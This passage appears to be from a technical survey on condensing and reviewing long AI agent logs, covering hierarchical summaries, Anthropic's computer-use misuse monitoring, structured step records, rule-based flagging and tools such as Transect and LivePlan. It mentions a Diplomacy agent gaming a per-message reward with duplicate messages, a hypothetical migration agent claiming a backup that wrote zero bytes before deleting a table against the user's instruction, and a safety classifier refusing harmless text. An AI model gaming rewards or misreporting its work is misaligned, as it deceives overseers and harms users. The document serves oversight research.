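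*BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later tested how much information the summaries contained. It generated questions about 30 public-domain books and had a model answer them from summaries of at most 300 tokens, each focused on one aspect, such as romance or crime. With GPT-4o-mini, merging scored 22.5 and the running summary 21.9 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. Merging was also slightly ahead with Llama 3.1 8B, and at every book length. The running summary's advantage in detail didn't appear in this test, perhaps because of the tight length limit or because the summaries had a set topic. On books of over 200,000 words, a plain search for relevant passages did as well as merging, which suggests that a reviewer with one specific question may not need a summary of the whole run.

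Both models were small even by 2025 standards, and the differences are under one point, so these results are not a strong reason to choose merging over a running summary with a current model.

### One summary per interaction, then one per user

Anthropic uses two levels of summaries to watch for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the system. The system addresses a problem that looks much like a cross-chunk error. A classifier that judges one request at a time can't tell whether a request to click a button on a website comes from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

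At the lower level, a model condenses each interaction (a prompt and Claude's response) into a few hundred tokens. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include screenshots. The summary follows a fixed structure covering the user's intent, any real-world effects and details such as the languages used. At the upper level, a model can take hundreds of these summaries in one call, usually from a single user, and write a report on the types of activity and their possible harms. The report cites representative interactions so that a person can check its conclusions. It also assigns a level of harm, which determines whether anyone reads the report.

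The prompt lists known harms and includes an instruction to flag anything else that is overtly harmful. With this instruction, the system caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't cover. A pipeline for agent trajectories could include the same open-ended instruction, since reviewers can rarely list every way a run might go wrong.

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared lower-level summaries with the originals. They rated 96% as accurate enough to judge harm and 98% as complete enough, meaning at most minor flaws. The summaries came from an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current model would probably do at least as well. But if the 98% rate held for a user with 300 interactions, about six summaries would lack something significant. Judging whether an interaction was harmful is also easier than working out why a migration failed, which may depend on a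 single line of output.

The upper level was harder to assess because its reports contain broader inferences. During the work, when a reviewer agreed that a report pointed to a possible violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable but give no figure. The check starts from reports that already look suspicious, so it would catch false alarms much more readily than harmless-sounding reports about harmful users. In agent reviews, a falsely reassuring report is more dangerous than a false alarm, so it would make sense to take some of the random samples from runs that look fine.

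The interactions in Anthropic's system can be largely independent of one another, but sub-agents work on parts of the same job. Combining their summaries at an upper level would therefore also require identifying which results the main agent relied on.

### Condensing a training run

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent's behaviour changes during training. The researchers trained a model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. Two training runs produced 6,400 trajectories. The researchers sampled these trajectories and condensed the samples in two stages, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

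A model call first shortened each trajectory from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, keeping the phases of the game, important tool calls and key strategic events. A second call condensed all 36 summaries from one training batch, about 360,000 tokens in total, into about 10,000. This second step compressed the text by a factor of 36, compared with five for the first. Grouping by batch also kept the summaries in training order, so Claude Opus 4.5 could read the 50 batch summaries and propose hypotheses about what had changed. Merging early and late games into the same summary would have erased those changes.

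Claude proposed 14 hypotheses, which three Diplomacy experts rated 0.90 out of 1 for helpfulness on average, higher than the hypotheses from two competing methods. Three models then had to tell which of two short samples came from early in training and which came from late, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Only three of the 14 hypotheses significantly improved the models' answers.

The test was hard on these hypotheses because each sample had only 250 tokens, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a claim about long-term strategy is difficult to recognize in a passage that short. Still, the gap between the ratings and the results suggests that asking reviewers whether a report seems useful can mislead evaluators.

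The two competing methods worked on the original text, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. The better method grouped related features together, and 26 of its 29 hypotheses passed the same test. The summaries captured broad changes, such as alliances against Germany and fewer mistakes with tools, but largely missed local habits, including the agent's growing tendency to speak like Napoleon.

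The features also exposed a more practical problem. The agent earned a small reward for each message it sent and had learned to send duplicates. It had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A summarizer could easily omit this repetition, since a good summary mentions a repeated message once.

### Updating after every step

A running summary can also be updated one step at a time. *PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small model that helps an agent search for information. The agent proposes four candidates for each next step, and PRInTS scores them by how much each is likely to help in reaching the correct answer. To keep track of what has happened so far, PRInTS rewrites a summary at every step from the original question, the previous summary, the latest tool response, the agent's new reasoning and its new tool call.

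Lee and colleagues tested whether this summary was a good substitute for the full record. With the summary as context, the agent answered 47.2% of questions correctly on average, across one benchmark and the two easier levels of another. It averaged 39.5% with the complete raw history, 39.9% with only the last four steps, and 44.1% with only the last two. On one of the benchmarks, the agent did better with the last two steps than with the summary, answering 61.0% correctly compared with 58.7%.

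More context made the scores worse unless it was condensed. This supports condensing a trajectory before a model judges it, even if the full trajectory would fit in the context window. However, PRInTS has only 4 billion parameters, and a long history probably impairs the judgments of large current models less. The test also shows only that the summary helped to pick the next step. A reviewer needs to understand earlier steps, and a detail that no longer matters for the next search may explain a failure.

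Updating the summary at every step of the migration would take 900 sequential calls. This is feasible while the agent is working, since each call is short and the agent needs time for its own steps. But the user's condition from step 110 would have to survive 529 rewrites before step 640, compared with six when the pipeline works in chunks of 75 steps.

The design of PRInTS suggests a way around this. The model receives the original question again with every update, so the question never depends on the summary. A reviewer's pipeline could likewise keep all of the user's messages word for word beside the running summary, since they usually make up a tiny part of a trajectory. The model would then still have the condition in its input when the agent deletes the table.

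## Extracting a structured record from every step

The pipelines described so far let a model decide, chunk by chunk, what belongs in a summary. With structured extraction, a developer makes that decision once by choosing the fields to fill for every step. Code can then count, sort and filter the resulting table before a model writes the report from it.

For the migration, 900 records of about 100 tokens each come to 90,000 tokens, which a model can read in one call. At 2,000 tokens a step, the 13-million-token research run would produce 6,500 records, or 650,000 tokens. That still fits in the largest context windows but is long enough to risk context rot, so code would have to filter the table before a model reads it.

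### From the log to the report

The pipeline has five stages:

1. A developer defines the fields.
2. A parser, which is ordinary code that reads a fixed format, copies what the log states outright, such as the tool's name, the exit code and the file path. A model fills the fields that take interpretation, such as the purpose of the step.
3. Code checks each value against the text of the step it came from.
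4. Code computes totals, lists of files, first and last occurrences and anything else that follows from the rows.
5. A model writes the report from the table, using the step numbers as source links.

It helps to leave as much as possible to the parser. Pakhomov and Nijkamp parsed 104 megabytes of agent logs into 16,737 events in 0.4 seconds on one processor core, whereas a model handling one step at a time would need 900 calls for the migration alone.

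Parsers break when the format changes, though, and every agent framework has its own format. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that surveys the files left by a run and looks for a matching parser in its collection. If it finds none, it writes one and saves it for reuse. Its records have fields for the action, the resulting observation, the code change and the outcome of any verification.

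Transect, the tool Pilditch and colleagues built, combines recorded events with labels from a model. A reusable file defines the activities to label, so all the runs of one kind of evaluation can share the definitions. One model can assign the labels in a single pass or in several, or a group of models can judge separately. Transect stores the judging settings with the results, which helps reviewers trace where a label came from.

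### Step 395 under two schemas

A schema lists a record's fields and the kind of value each may hold. Here is the migration's backup step under two schemas that differ in one field.

| Field | Schema A | Schema B |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 395 | 395 |
| Tool | Shell | Shell |
| Action | Back up the old table | Back up the old table |
| Reported status | Success | Success |
| Bytes written | 0 | (no such field) |

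With schema A, a line of code can find every backup that wrote zero bytes, however long the run. Schema B's record doesn't show that the backup file was empty, and validation can't catch the omission because every value in the record is correct. A model writing from schema B would report that the agent backed up the table at step 395 and deleted it at step 640, with accurate links to both steps. The reviewer could still find the zero by opening step 395, but would see nothing in the report to suggest checking it.

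Neither schema has a place for the user's condition. Both would need a field for instructions that still apply, which step 110 would fill, and another that marks a step as a check of earlier work. Code could then list all checks of the backup between steps 395 and 640 and get an empty list. With these two fields, even schema B would be enough to report that nobody had checked the backup, though not that the file was empty. Summaries seldom mention things that didn't happen, but a table with a row for every step makes such gaps fairly easy to find.

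### A published schema for a whole run

*GENMEM* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt its system uses to condense one trajectory into nine text fields. The system collects lessons for future agents, but most of the fields would also be useful to a reviewer. The last column shows what a good record of the migration might contain.

| Field | Content | The migration |
|---|---|---|
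| run_id | An identifier | Migration 1 |
| evaluation | The outcome as far as the evidence establishes it | Failure: the user's condition was unmet |
| prediction | The agent's final answer | A complete, backed-up migration |
| trajectory_summary | A numbered list of steps | Instruction, backup, deletion, final message |
| decisive_steps | The steps that most affected the final answer | 395 and 640 |
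| evidence_or_calculation | Concrete evidence visible in the run | A backup file of 0 bytes |
| success_signal | Why a correct run is worth reusing, or a statement that no verified success exists | No verified success |
| failure_signal | The likely point where a run went wrong, or the remaining risks of a correct one | The agent deleted the table without a check |
| low_evidence_notes | Caveats about thin evidence | Only the agent's own message supports the claim of a backup |

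When filling the fields, the model must not invent tools, sources or calculations, and it must mark a run that contains only a direct answer as low-evidence. It labels each attempt as a success, a failure or unverified. A missing result counts as unverified, so an untested run isn't mistaken for a success or a failure. Many agent runs end with only the agent's claim that the job is done, and a reviewer should know when that is the case.

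The schema is a poor replacement for step records. A model has to read the whole run, or summaries of it, before it can fill the fields. All nine values are free text, which code can't add up or filter reliably, and the schema doesn't require step numbers. It would work better at the top of a report, with the table of steps underneath.

### Checking the values

A record in the right format can still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all current models returned valid JSON, the usual text format for such records, but even the best got only 83.0% of the values right when the source was text. At that rate, if errors were independent, a record with five fields would be entirely correct about 39% of the time. Agent logs may be easier to extract from than the benchmark's texts, particularly where a parser copies the values.

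Many providers can force a model's output to follow a schema by blocking any token that would break it. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that this can reduce the number of valid extractions when the schema is complex. Claude models produced 12 to 15 valid extractions out of 35 when the schema was only in the prompt, but 5 when the provider enforced it. This is probably because a model working from a prompt can skip a difficult field or leave it empty and still get the rest right. A schema for agent steps should therefore be short and flat, and every field should accept "not stated".

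A more useful safeguard is to require a quotation with each fact. The extraction prompt in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) requires an exact quote of under 12 words. Code can then search for the quote in the step and reject the fact if it isn't there. The model must also keep serial numbers unchanged, because a higher number means a newer fact. However, the prompt allows at most six facts per 256-token window, and a dense tool result can easily contain more.

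This kind of check catches invented values, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that it misses omissions, values filed under the wrong source and misreadings. If the tool result at step 395 lists several files, a model could copy the size of the wrong one into "bytes written", and the number would pass because it appears in the text. Recounting some of the totals directly from the raw log with separately written code can catch some of these errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did this for five runs and found no mismatches.

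### Do records help a model find the fault?

Evidence comes from two systems, both applied to runs much shorter than the migration. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns every step into a record with three groups of fields. The first covers the step's goal, instructions and purpose; the second covers its reasoning, action, tool call and output; and the third covers signals such as the agent's confidence and whether it considers the task finished.

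A model then runs ten checks on these fields, one for each type of failure. The check for mismatched actions, for example, compares the purpose stated in one step with the tool and arguments in the next. Step 395 would pass because its backup command matches the stated purpose of making a backup. Finally, a model picks the decisive error from the candidates the checks found.

On 303 trajectories into which Bi and colleagues had inserted errors, this method found the exact faulty step in 31.4% of cases with GPT-5.1. The same model scored 3.3% when given the whole raw trajectory at once and 1.3% when given it step by step. But the inserted errors belong to the same ten types that the method checks for. On 58 trajectories from an older collection that other researchers had annotated by hand, the method scored 22.4% and the step-by-step approach scored 24.1%. Bi and colleagues attribute this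 partly to the labels, which generally mark the first mistake, while their system picks the one with the greatest effect. Even so, most of the method's advantage depends on whether its developers anticipated the type of error.

The checks also take time. A run of 120 steps needed 242 model calls and about 750 seconds. At two calls a step, the migration would need around 1,800 calls. The computation needed to search for loops grows faster than the number of steps because the search compares stretches of the run in pairs.

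Li and colleagues come closer to isolating how much the records contribute. They used F1 to score how well a model identified the faulty steps in failed coding runs. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are faulty with the share of faulty steps that the model flags.

| Configuration | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Tokens per run, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the raw log | 16.2 | 18.8 | 58,500 |
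| Simple diagnosis loop | 19.2 | 19.3 | 44,800 |
| The same with extracted records | 28.1 | 29.5 | 37,900 |
| The same with records in a tree | 46.6 | 48.0 | 31,100 |

Extraction added 9 or 10 points, and arranging the records in a tree added another 18 or so. The tree separates steps that only inspect something from steps that change the code or its environment, and it groups the inspection steps under the state in which they took place. For the migration, this would put the backup and the deletion on a short list of changes, apart from hundreds of steps that only read files. The three models tested are old by now and even the best scores are low, but the ranking was the same for all three. This result suggests that a schema for agent steps should at least record whether the step changed anything.

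### A live record of a run

The live trace model of Pakhomov and Nijkamp goes through all these stages while the agent is still working. It has three main layers.

The first is the event ledger, a list to which the program only adds. The program turns each piece of the agent's log into a typed event, such as a message, tool call or tool result, with a reference to the original text. Messages and tool results also include a digital fingerprint of the full text, so any later tampering would show. The program sets unreadable lines aside and counts them. *ESAA* (2026) applies the same principle, which it calls event sourcing, to software agents. The log of events is permanent, and code works out the current state from it.

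The second layer is the typed state, which the program updates with each event. It includes the agent's goal, its current activity, unanswered tool calls, costs, the files it has touched and facts taken from tool results. The program stores each fact under its source and name. It keeps only a limited number of facts, but when it drops a numerical one, the value remains in a running count and sum.

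The log repeats a message's token count on every record for that message, so summing all the records overstated input tokens by a factor of up to 3.49.

The program keeps a short digest of each turn. When a later event changes the meaning of an earlier one, the program adds a corrected digest that supersedes the old one. For example, it can recognize that a user interrupted the agent only when the next message arrives and some tool calls are still unanswered.

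The program compiles the third layer, the views, from this state. A human observer gets a web page with the goal, the current activity, warnings, key figures and links from each episode to its source. It also shows how far into the run it extends and how many lines were unreadable. The agent gets a compact block of text with the same core information.

The program follows only the main agent, so it would leave out most of the research run, which sub-agents carried out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say they have not tested records of several agents or sessions.

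### Questions about twelve real sessions

Using the twelve working sessions introduced earlier, Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared the compiled view with the end of the raw log. They also tried a flat log, a compacted text of the whole run, with the same limit of 100,000 characters. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5:

| What the model read | Average score | Score on "which files?" | Input tokens, all sessions |
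|---|---|---|---|
| End of the raw log | 0.48 | 0.13 | 779,000 |
| Flat log | 0.62 | 0.71 | 479,000 |
| Compiled view | 0.87 | 1.00 | 57,000 |

The view used under 5,000 tokens per session, about 14 times fewer than the raw log. With the view, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 and cost 8 cents in total, while Sonnet 5 with the raw log cost $2.37 and did much worse. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated the whole test, Sonnet 5 scored 0.86 with the view and 0.51 with the raw log. The pattern also held on twelve artificial sessions, whose logs anyone can regenerate from the published code.

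These scores are weaker evidence for the view than they seem, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed the questions and the view together. Each question asks for something the view explicitly labels. A few lines of code could read the answers from the typed state and get nearly all of them right without a model. One of the six questions, about unanswered tool calls, measured almost nothing because the answer was "none" in eleven of the twelve sessions.

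Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore regard the savings in tokens and cost as the result that carries over to other settings, and only where the schema covers what the reader wants to know. Leaving out whatever the test doesn't cover can make a view as cheap as one likes, and this test didn't include questions such as whether anyone checked the backup.

### Adding up 120 numbers

The second experiment tested the view as an agent's working memory. It is also relevant to reports, because a model that states how many commands failed in 900 steps must similarly keep a count over a long record.

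The agent had to open 120 files in sequence, each containing a number and the name of the next file, and write down the sum of the numbers. One group of runs had the compiled view, refreshed every five steps, and the last five steps as context. A second group had the full history. A third had the full history plus one added instruction, to keep a running note at every step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this note a scratchpad.

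| Context | Correct sums | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled view and last five steps | 30 of 30 | $1.59 |
| Full history | 8 of 30 | $7.13 |
| Full history and scratchpad | 30 of 30 | $0.97 |

The full history was only about 33,000 tokens by the end, so all of it, including every number, fitted easily in the context window. The model still failed in 22 of 30 runs. Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, was off in all the runs, and turning it on might narrow the gap. The costs are also not quite comparable, because every setup except the full history without notes got the discount for repeated input.

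In smaller tests during development, the agent got 10 out of 10 sums right when it had the view plus the full history, but each run cost $7.63. When it had a short view that listed every value but not the total, it got only 4 out of 10. The accuracy therefore came from including the total, which code had computed, while the short context kept the cost down. This is a strong argument for having code do the counting in a report.

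It is a weaker argument for the live trace model as a whole, because a fifteen-line script that picked out the numbers and added them up also scored 10 out of 10, for $0.67 a run. The larger system adds a state that people can audit and a page for the observer that comes from the same state. Searching the log for relevant steps failed in all ten runs, because a sum needs all the numbers and a search returns only the ten best matches.

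Running summaries did badly too. With a limit of about 400 words, they failed in all three runs with 30 files and all three with 60. Without the limit, they succeeded in 3 of 5 runs with 30 files, 4 of 5 with 60 and 3 of 10 with 120. The numbers of runs are tiny, but they suggest that a word limit can force figures out of a summary without anyone noticing, and that a summary with no limit still becomes unreliable over a long run.

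### When the extracting model refuses

In another version of the task, the files stated their numbers in ordinary sentences, so the original parser found none of them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried several replacements on 60 files, with three runs each. A parser they adapted to the three sentence patterns in use and a small language model both got every sum right. Extraction with the model cost about 2 cents a run.

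A stronger model did worse. All three of its runs failed at first because its safety classifier refused about 37 of 85 batches of log text as suspicious. The text was harmless, and the same pieces passed when the program submitted them one at a time. After repairs, two of the runs succeeded.

Three runs on one kind of text can't show that small models are better at extraction. But refusals could be a bigger problem for reviewers, who often examine trajectories because they involve hacking or other dangerous subjects. If the pipeline treats a refused batch as empty, the table may omit the most worrying steps. A record should therefore distinguish "refused" from "nothing found".

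### Eleven requirements and the failures behind them

Pakhomov and Nijkamp arrived at eleven requirements for this kind of state by running the system, tracing each failure and fixing it. The requirements fall into four groups and are numbered as in the original list.

| Kind of failure | What happened | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Facts were missing | The view named files without their contents, so agents kept re-reading them. Another version displayed the last 40 of about 61 facts without saying so. In longer runs, early values dropped out. | Carry facts, not just references (1). Never shorten silently (3). Keep totals when values drop out (6). |
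| Facts got mixed up | Thirty numbers with the same name became one. Equal numbers from different files merged. A file that the agent read twice counted twice. | Keep every occurrence (2). Separate facts by source (4). Recognize repeated readings (7). |
| The final sum was wrong | Agents slipped when they added 30 values at the end. Others received a correct total and added the latest number again. | Compute totals by code (5). State what each total covers (11). |
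| The extracting model was unreliable | It filed one quantity under "contribution", "adjustment" and "advancement". It refused batches. It invented a value that raised a total by 41. | Fix the names of fields (8). Cope with refusals (9). Check values against the text (10). |

A report that lists only 40 of the failed commands should also give the total number. It should count identical error messages from different steps as separate errors, but count an error only once if the agent looked it up again later.

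Requirement 11 came from five runs in which the view displayed the right total but the agent counted the last file again. That file was already in the total but also appeared among the last five steps, and the view didn't indicate the overlap. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp added a line to each total stating what it already included, all five runs succeeded. A reviewer could make the same mistake by combining the totals in a report on an unfinished run with the latest steps of the log, so the report should give the last step each total covers.

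Pakhomov and Nijkamp derived the requirements from artificial tasks they designed, and treat them as hypotheses. They expect the first seven to apply to any limited state used for similar tasks, and requirements 8 to 10 to apply only when a model does the extraction.

### A sum that depends on order

To find the limits of the method, they changed the sum. In the new task, the agent adds the first number, subtracts the second, adds the third and so on:

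S = d₁ − d₂ + d₃ − d₄ + …

If the agent encounters the numbers in the order 5, 8, 3, the answer is 0. If the order is 8, 5, 3, the answer is 6. The ordinary total is 16 in both cases, so the running sum in the view can't determine the answer.

With 60 files, the agent with the view got 3 of 10 right and the agent with the full history got 6 of 10, a difference that could be chance. With 120 files, both failed every time. The agent with the scratchpad succeeded in 5 of 5 and 9 of 10 runs, because a model that keeps its own notes can adapt them to the task. But its notes are harder to trust because no code checks them.

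A table of steps is less limited than the view in this respect because it keeps the step numbers, and code can compute the alternating sum from them. But the pipeline loses the order when it reduces the rows to totals. For example, "one backup, one deletion" is true of a run whichever came first. A later section covers this problem in full.

### What the schema's author did not foresee

The main objection to structured extraction is that a schema records only what its author thought of. *Mnemon* (2026) argues that extraction requires deciding what counts as a fact before anyone has asked a question, and that each new kind of data needs a new schema. Its memory system for agents therefore keeps the raw records and interprets them only when a question arrives. This system was 7.3 points more accurate than one that used the same decision model to organize the memory in advance.

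Other tests on conversations also favour the original text. In *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026), unaltered passages beat extracted records by 15.9 points on 699 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), which also used 699 LoCoMo questions, examined 58 questions that a system could answer from the passages but not from the records. In 29.3% of these cases, no record contained the fact. In another 39.7%, the fact appeared only in a field of raw context, not as a typed fact of its own. This second group resembles a step record that quotes the line about zero bytes but has no field for the size. Code that filters by field would miss the size, though a model that reads the quotation can still notice it.

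*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compares several ways of writing memories and recommends preserving context over filtering out details early, because some details matter only in combination with later ones. The measured differences were often small. For example, storing both sides of a conversation instead of only the user's raised one score from 24.2 to 25.5.

The objection is weaker for agent runs than for conversations. Nobody knows what a user will ask about an old chat, but reviewers of a migration know they will want to check backups, deletions and user instructions. Tool results also have a more regular format than conversation. A schema is easy to extend as long as the pipeline keeps the raw log. A parser can fill a new field for an entire run in seconds, while a model has to reread the run's 1.8 million tokens.

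But someone has to notice that the field is missing. In schema B, the backup looks fine, so the reviewer has no reason to ask for its size. In the case of the eleven requirements, the researchers found the gap because they knew the correct sum, saw that the agent's answer was wrong and worked backwards. A reviewer usually has no correct answer to compare with.

A partial remedy is to add a free-text field to the schema for anything in the tool's output that doesn't fit the reported status, much like the open-ended instruction in Anthropic's monitoring system. At step 395, a model that has only 2,000 tokens to read and is told to look for contradictions is much more likely to detect the zero than one that has to summarize 75 steps. The field would produce false alarms, and code couldn't add up its contents, but the reviewer could read the entries for the few dozen steps that changed something.

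## Flagging steps with fixed rules before summarizing

A table of records has a row for every step, including the hundreds where nothing of interest happened. Rule-based flagging drops most of those steps and gives the model that writes the report only the steps that match a test, along with some of their neighbours. The tests take very little compute and give the same result every time, but the model never receives anything they miss.

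### What rules can test

| Test | Example of a match | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exit codes | A command ends with a code other than 0 | A command that fails but reports success |
| Error strings | "Command not found", "permission denied" | An error in unexpected words |
| Forbidden commands | A command that deletes a table | The same deletion inside a script |
| Loops | The same call several times in a row | Retries with slightly different arguments |
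| Token spikes | A step many times longer than the median | A serious mistake in a few words |
| Compactions | A recorded event or a sudden drop in context size | Which facts the agent lost |
| File accesses | One agent reads a file that another wrote | Whether the reader used the contents |

Many of these tests are simple text searches. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* includes a scanner that searches the agent's messages for "password", "secret" and "token" without calling a model. Rules can also shorten a single tool result. The agent in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) works with build tools that print thousands of lines. It keeps the first and last 1,000 characters of each output, plus any line that matches one of 70 failure patterns.

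Other rules check system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, instead of the text of commands. The system in *AgentSpy* (2026) works this way, so rewording a command doesn't hide what it does. Each alert lists the rule, the call and the process that made it. The general rules flagged four of five categories of attack in malicious add-ons for agents and raised no alerts on harmless tasks. They would be less useful for the migration, because a command to delete a table can look like any other message to the database server.

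A rule tests for a visible sign of a behaviour, which may be a poor substitute for the behaviour. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value in 15% of calls. One of their rules recorded a check whenever the agent repeated an earlier calculation, so it counted loops as checks and missed agents that silently replaced the wrong number with the right one. Silent replacements made up 10% to 85% of the faults whose outcome the rules could determine. Agreement with human reviewers on whether the agent had checked was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

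### From flagged steps to a report

The pipeline has four stages:

1. Code runs every rule on every step and stores the step number, the name of the rule and the matching text.
2. It adds a few steps on either side of each flagged step and joins excerpts that overlap.
3. It puts the excerpts in order, keeps the original step numbers and marks how many steps are missing between excerpts.
4. A model writes the report from the excerpts, with source links.

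Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns before and after a moment of interest, which they say can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript. That usually covers a failed command and the agent's response to it. For a loop of 30 steps, the excerpt should run from the start of the loop to a few steps after its end, to show the model how the agent got out.

Suppose the rules catch a share r of the relevant facts, including those in neighbouring steps, and the summarizer's retention rate for the facts it receives is s. The probability that a relevant fact reaches the report is then

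r × s.

If the rules have a recall of 0.8 and the summarizer retains 90% of the relevant facts in the flagged steps, the report contains 72% of the relevant facts. A perfect summarizer would raise this to only 80%, while keeping the same summarizer and raising the rules' recall to 0.95 would raise it to 85.5%.

Looser rules catch more important steps but also raise more false alarms, which add up quickly because most steps are harmless. Suppose 10 of the migration's 900 steps matter and the rules catch eight of them. The table shows the results at different false-alarm rates among the other 890 steps.

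| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Steps to read, with five on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44.5 | 15% | Up to 578 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 47% | Up to 186 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 90% | Up to 98 |

If the rules flag 5% of steps, the excerpts could contain almost two-thirds of the run, or 1.2 million tokens, although overlaps would reduce this. The pipeline would then need to split the text into chunks again. A search for the word "error" could easily flag more than 5% of steps in a log full of test results.

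Small tests can't rule out such rates. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested rules and model judges on 400 scripted runs of a customer-support agent. The best model judge raised no false alarms on 100 fault-free runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs had faults, between 55% and 100% of its alarms would be correct. Artificial test data can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's detectors scored perfectly on synthetic traces, but a threshold on the number of tool calls also flagged real runs that needed that many.

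### Two rules on the migration

A rule that flags failed commands misses step 395 because the backup command reported success, so the model never receives the line about the empty file.

A rule that flags table deletions catches step 640. With five steps of context on each side, the model reads steps 635 to 645, about 22,000 tokens. This excerpt leaves out the user's condition, 530 steps before the deletion, and the empty backup, 245 steps before it, so the deletion looks like an ordinary clean-up. The report would probably mention the deletion, but not that it broke an instruction.

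Two more rules would fix this, one that flags every user message and one that flags any newly written file of zero bytes. The model would then get three excerpts, around steps 110, 395 and 640, totaling 33 steps and 66,000 tokens. These excerpts make up less than 4% of the run and contain everything needed to recognize the problem. The empty-file rule takes little compute and is precise, but a developer has to think of it before the backup fails.

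### Transect: recorded facts and judged labels on one axis

Pilditch and colleagues published Transect in October 2026. Its rules flag turns, but a reviewer can also open a turn that no rule flagged.

Transect's pipeline first converts the log to a common format and numbers the agent's outputs. It then selects the attempts to analyse, runs the scanners, stores their results in tables and produces a report. By default, it selects the earliest successful attempt, so anyone investigating failures should change that setting.

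Transect has two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners extract recorded facts without calling a model. The built-in ones cover token use, compactions, human input and evaluation setup. If the log doesn't record compactions, Transect can infer likely ones from drops in context size, and it labels them as inferred. Judged scanners use a model to divide the run into phases and to classify sub-agents by the task the main agent gave them.

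The shared axis has one turn for each model output. Sub-agents have their own lanes on it, and a human message appears at the first turn whose input includes it. The axis mostly shows order rather than elapsed time, and it can't show whether two agents worked at the same time.

In the 13-million-token research run, the structural scanners placed 57 messages from the human operator and eight compactions on this axis. Combined with the judged labels, these showed that most of the early work was setup, during which the operator often sent messages to sort out permissions. A new phase began within ten tool calls of 28 of the 57 messages. That doesn't show that the messages caused the changes, since the operator may have been responding to a change already under way.

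A simple comparison with public registries could not confirm 18 of the 46 references in the agent's paper, compared with four of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented a source, but a reviewer now has 18 references to check instead of 46.

For the judged labels, Claude Opus 4.7 classified each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, with up to three outputs before and after as context. All five answers agreed for 474 outputs (81.7%) on the type of research activity and for 476 (82.1%) on the part of the project. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but they may still be wrong, because the same model with the same prompt can repeat a mistake and Pilditch and colleagues had no expert labels for comparison.

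Only two outputs got the label "hypothesising". The agent may have rarely hypothesised, or the judge may have missed it because each output could have only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that a behaviour didn't occur.

Transect can also have a model review labels with confidence or agreement below 0.6, along with a random sample of about 5% of the others. The reviewing model is given the original answer, so this isn't an independent check. The built-in phase judge is given short excerpts of the agent's messages and reasoning, plus the names of its tools. It isn't given the tool results, so it couldn't detect the empty backup at step 395.

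Pilditch and colleagues added a scanner for shared files, which matches each recorded read to an earlier write by a different agent session. It found 922 such accesses across 131 sessions, and two-thirds of them involved the folder with the paper. Working out their purpose was harder:

| How Transect determined the purpose | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By rule | 150 | 16% |
| By a model judge | 214 | 23% |
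| Unclear | 558 | 61% |

The judge gave the same answer all five times on 166 of its 214 records. In one case, a sub-agent told to fix nine problems from a review opened the review document, and the judge answered all five times that it was responding to an assessment. The record shows only that the sub-agent opened the file, so a reviewer has to check its later edits to find out whether it fixed the problems. The scanner also missed exchanges through direct messages and through shell commands it couldn't parse, so the 922 records leave out some of the agents' interactions.

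### Watching a programming agent

Rules can also determine when to call a model during a run. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, August 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that checks each step before the agent carries it out. The checks take a few milliseconds and use two simplified versions of the trajectory. The first is a graph of the agent's thoughts and actions, in which repetition appears as a path back to an earlier point. The second is a sequence of phases: finding the bug, reproducing it, editing the code and validating the fix.

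The rules cover ten kinds of drift in four groups:

- **Plan violations:** the agent edits before it has located the bug, finishes without an edit or submits without validating.
- **Oscillation:** it repeats the same thoughts or actions without making progress.
- **Stagnation:** it stays in one of the four phases for too long.
- **Repeated actions:** it returns to something it has already done.

LivePlan can block steps in the first two groups. Steps in the other two may be legitimate, so it lets the agent continue and adds advice. A model writes specific advice only if a rule has fired and at least five steps have passed since its last advice. The model reads only the task and the recent steps.

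Liu and colleagues compared this with calling the model every five steps. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems.

| Agent's model | No monitor | Advice every five steps | Advice when a rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

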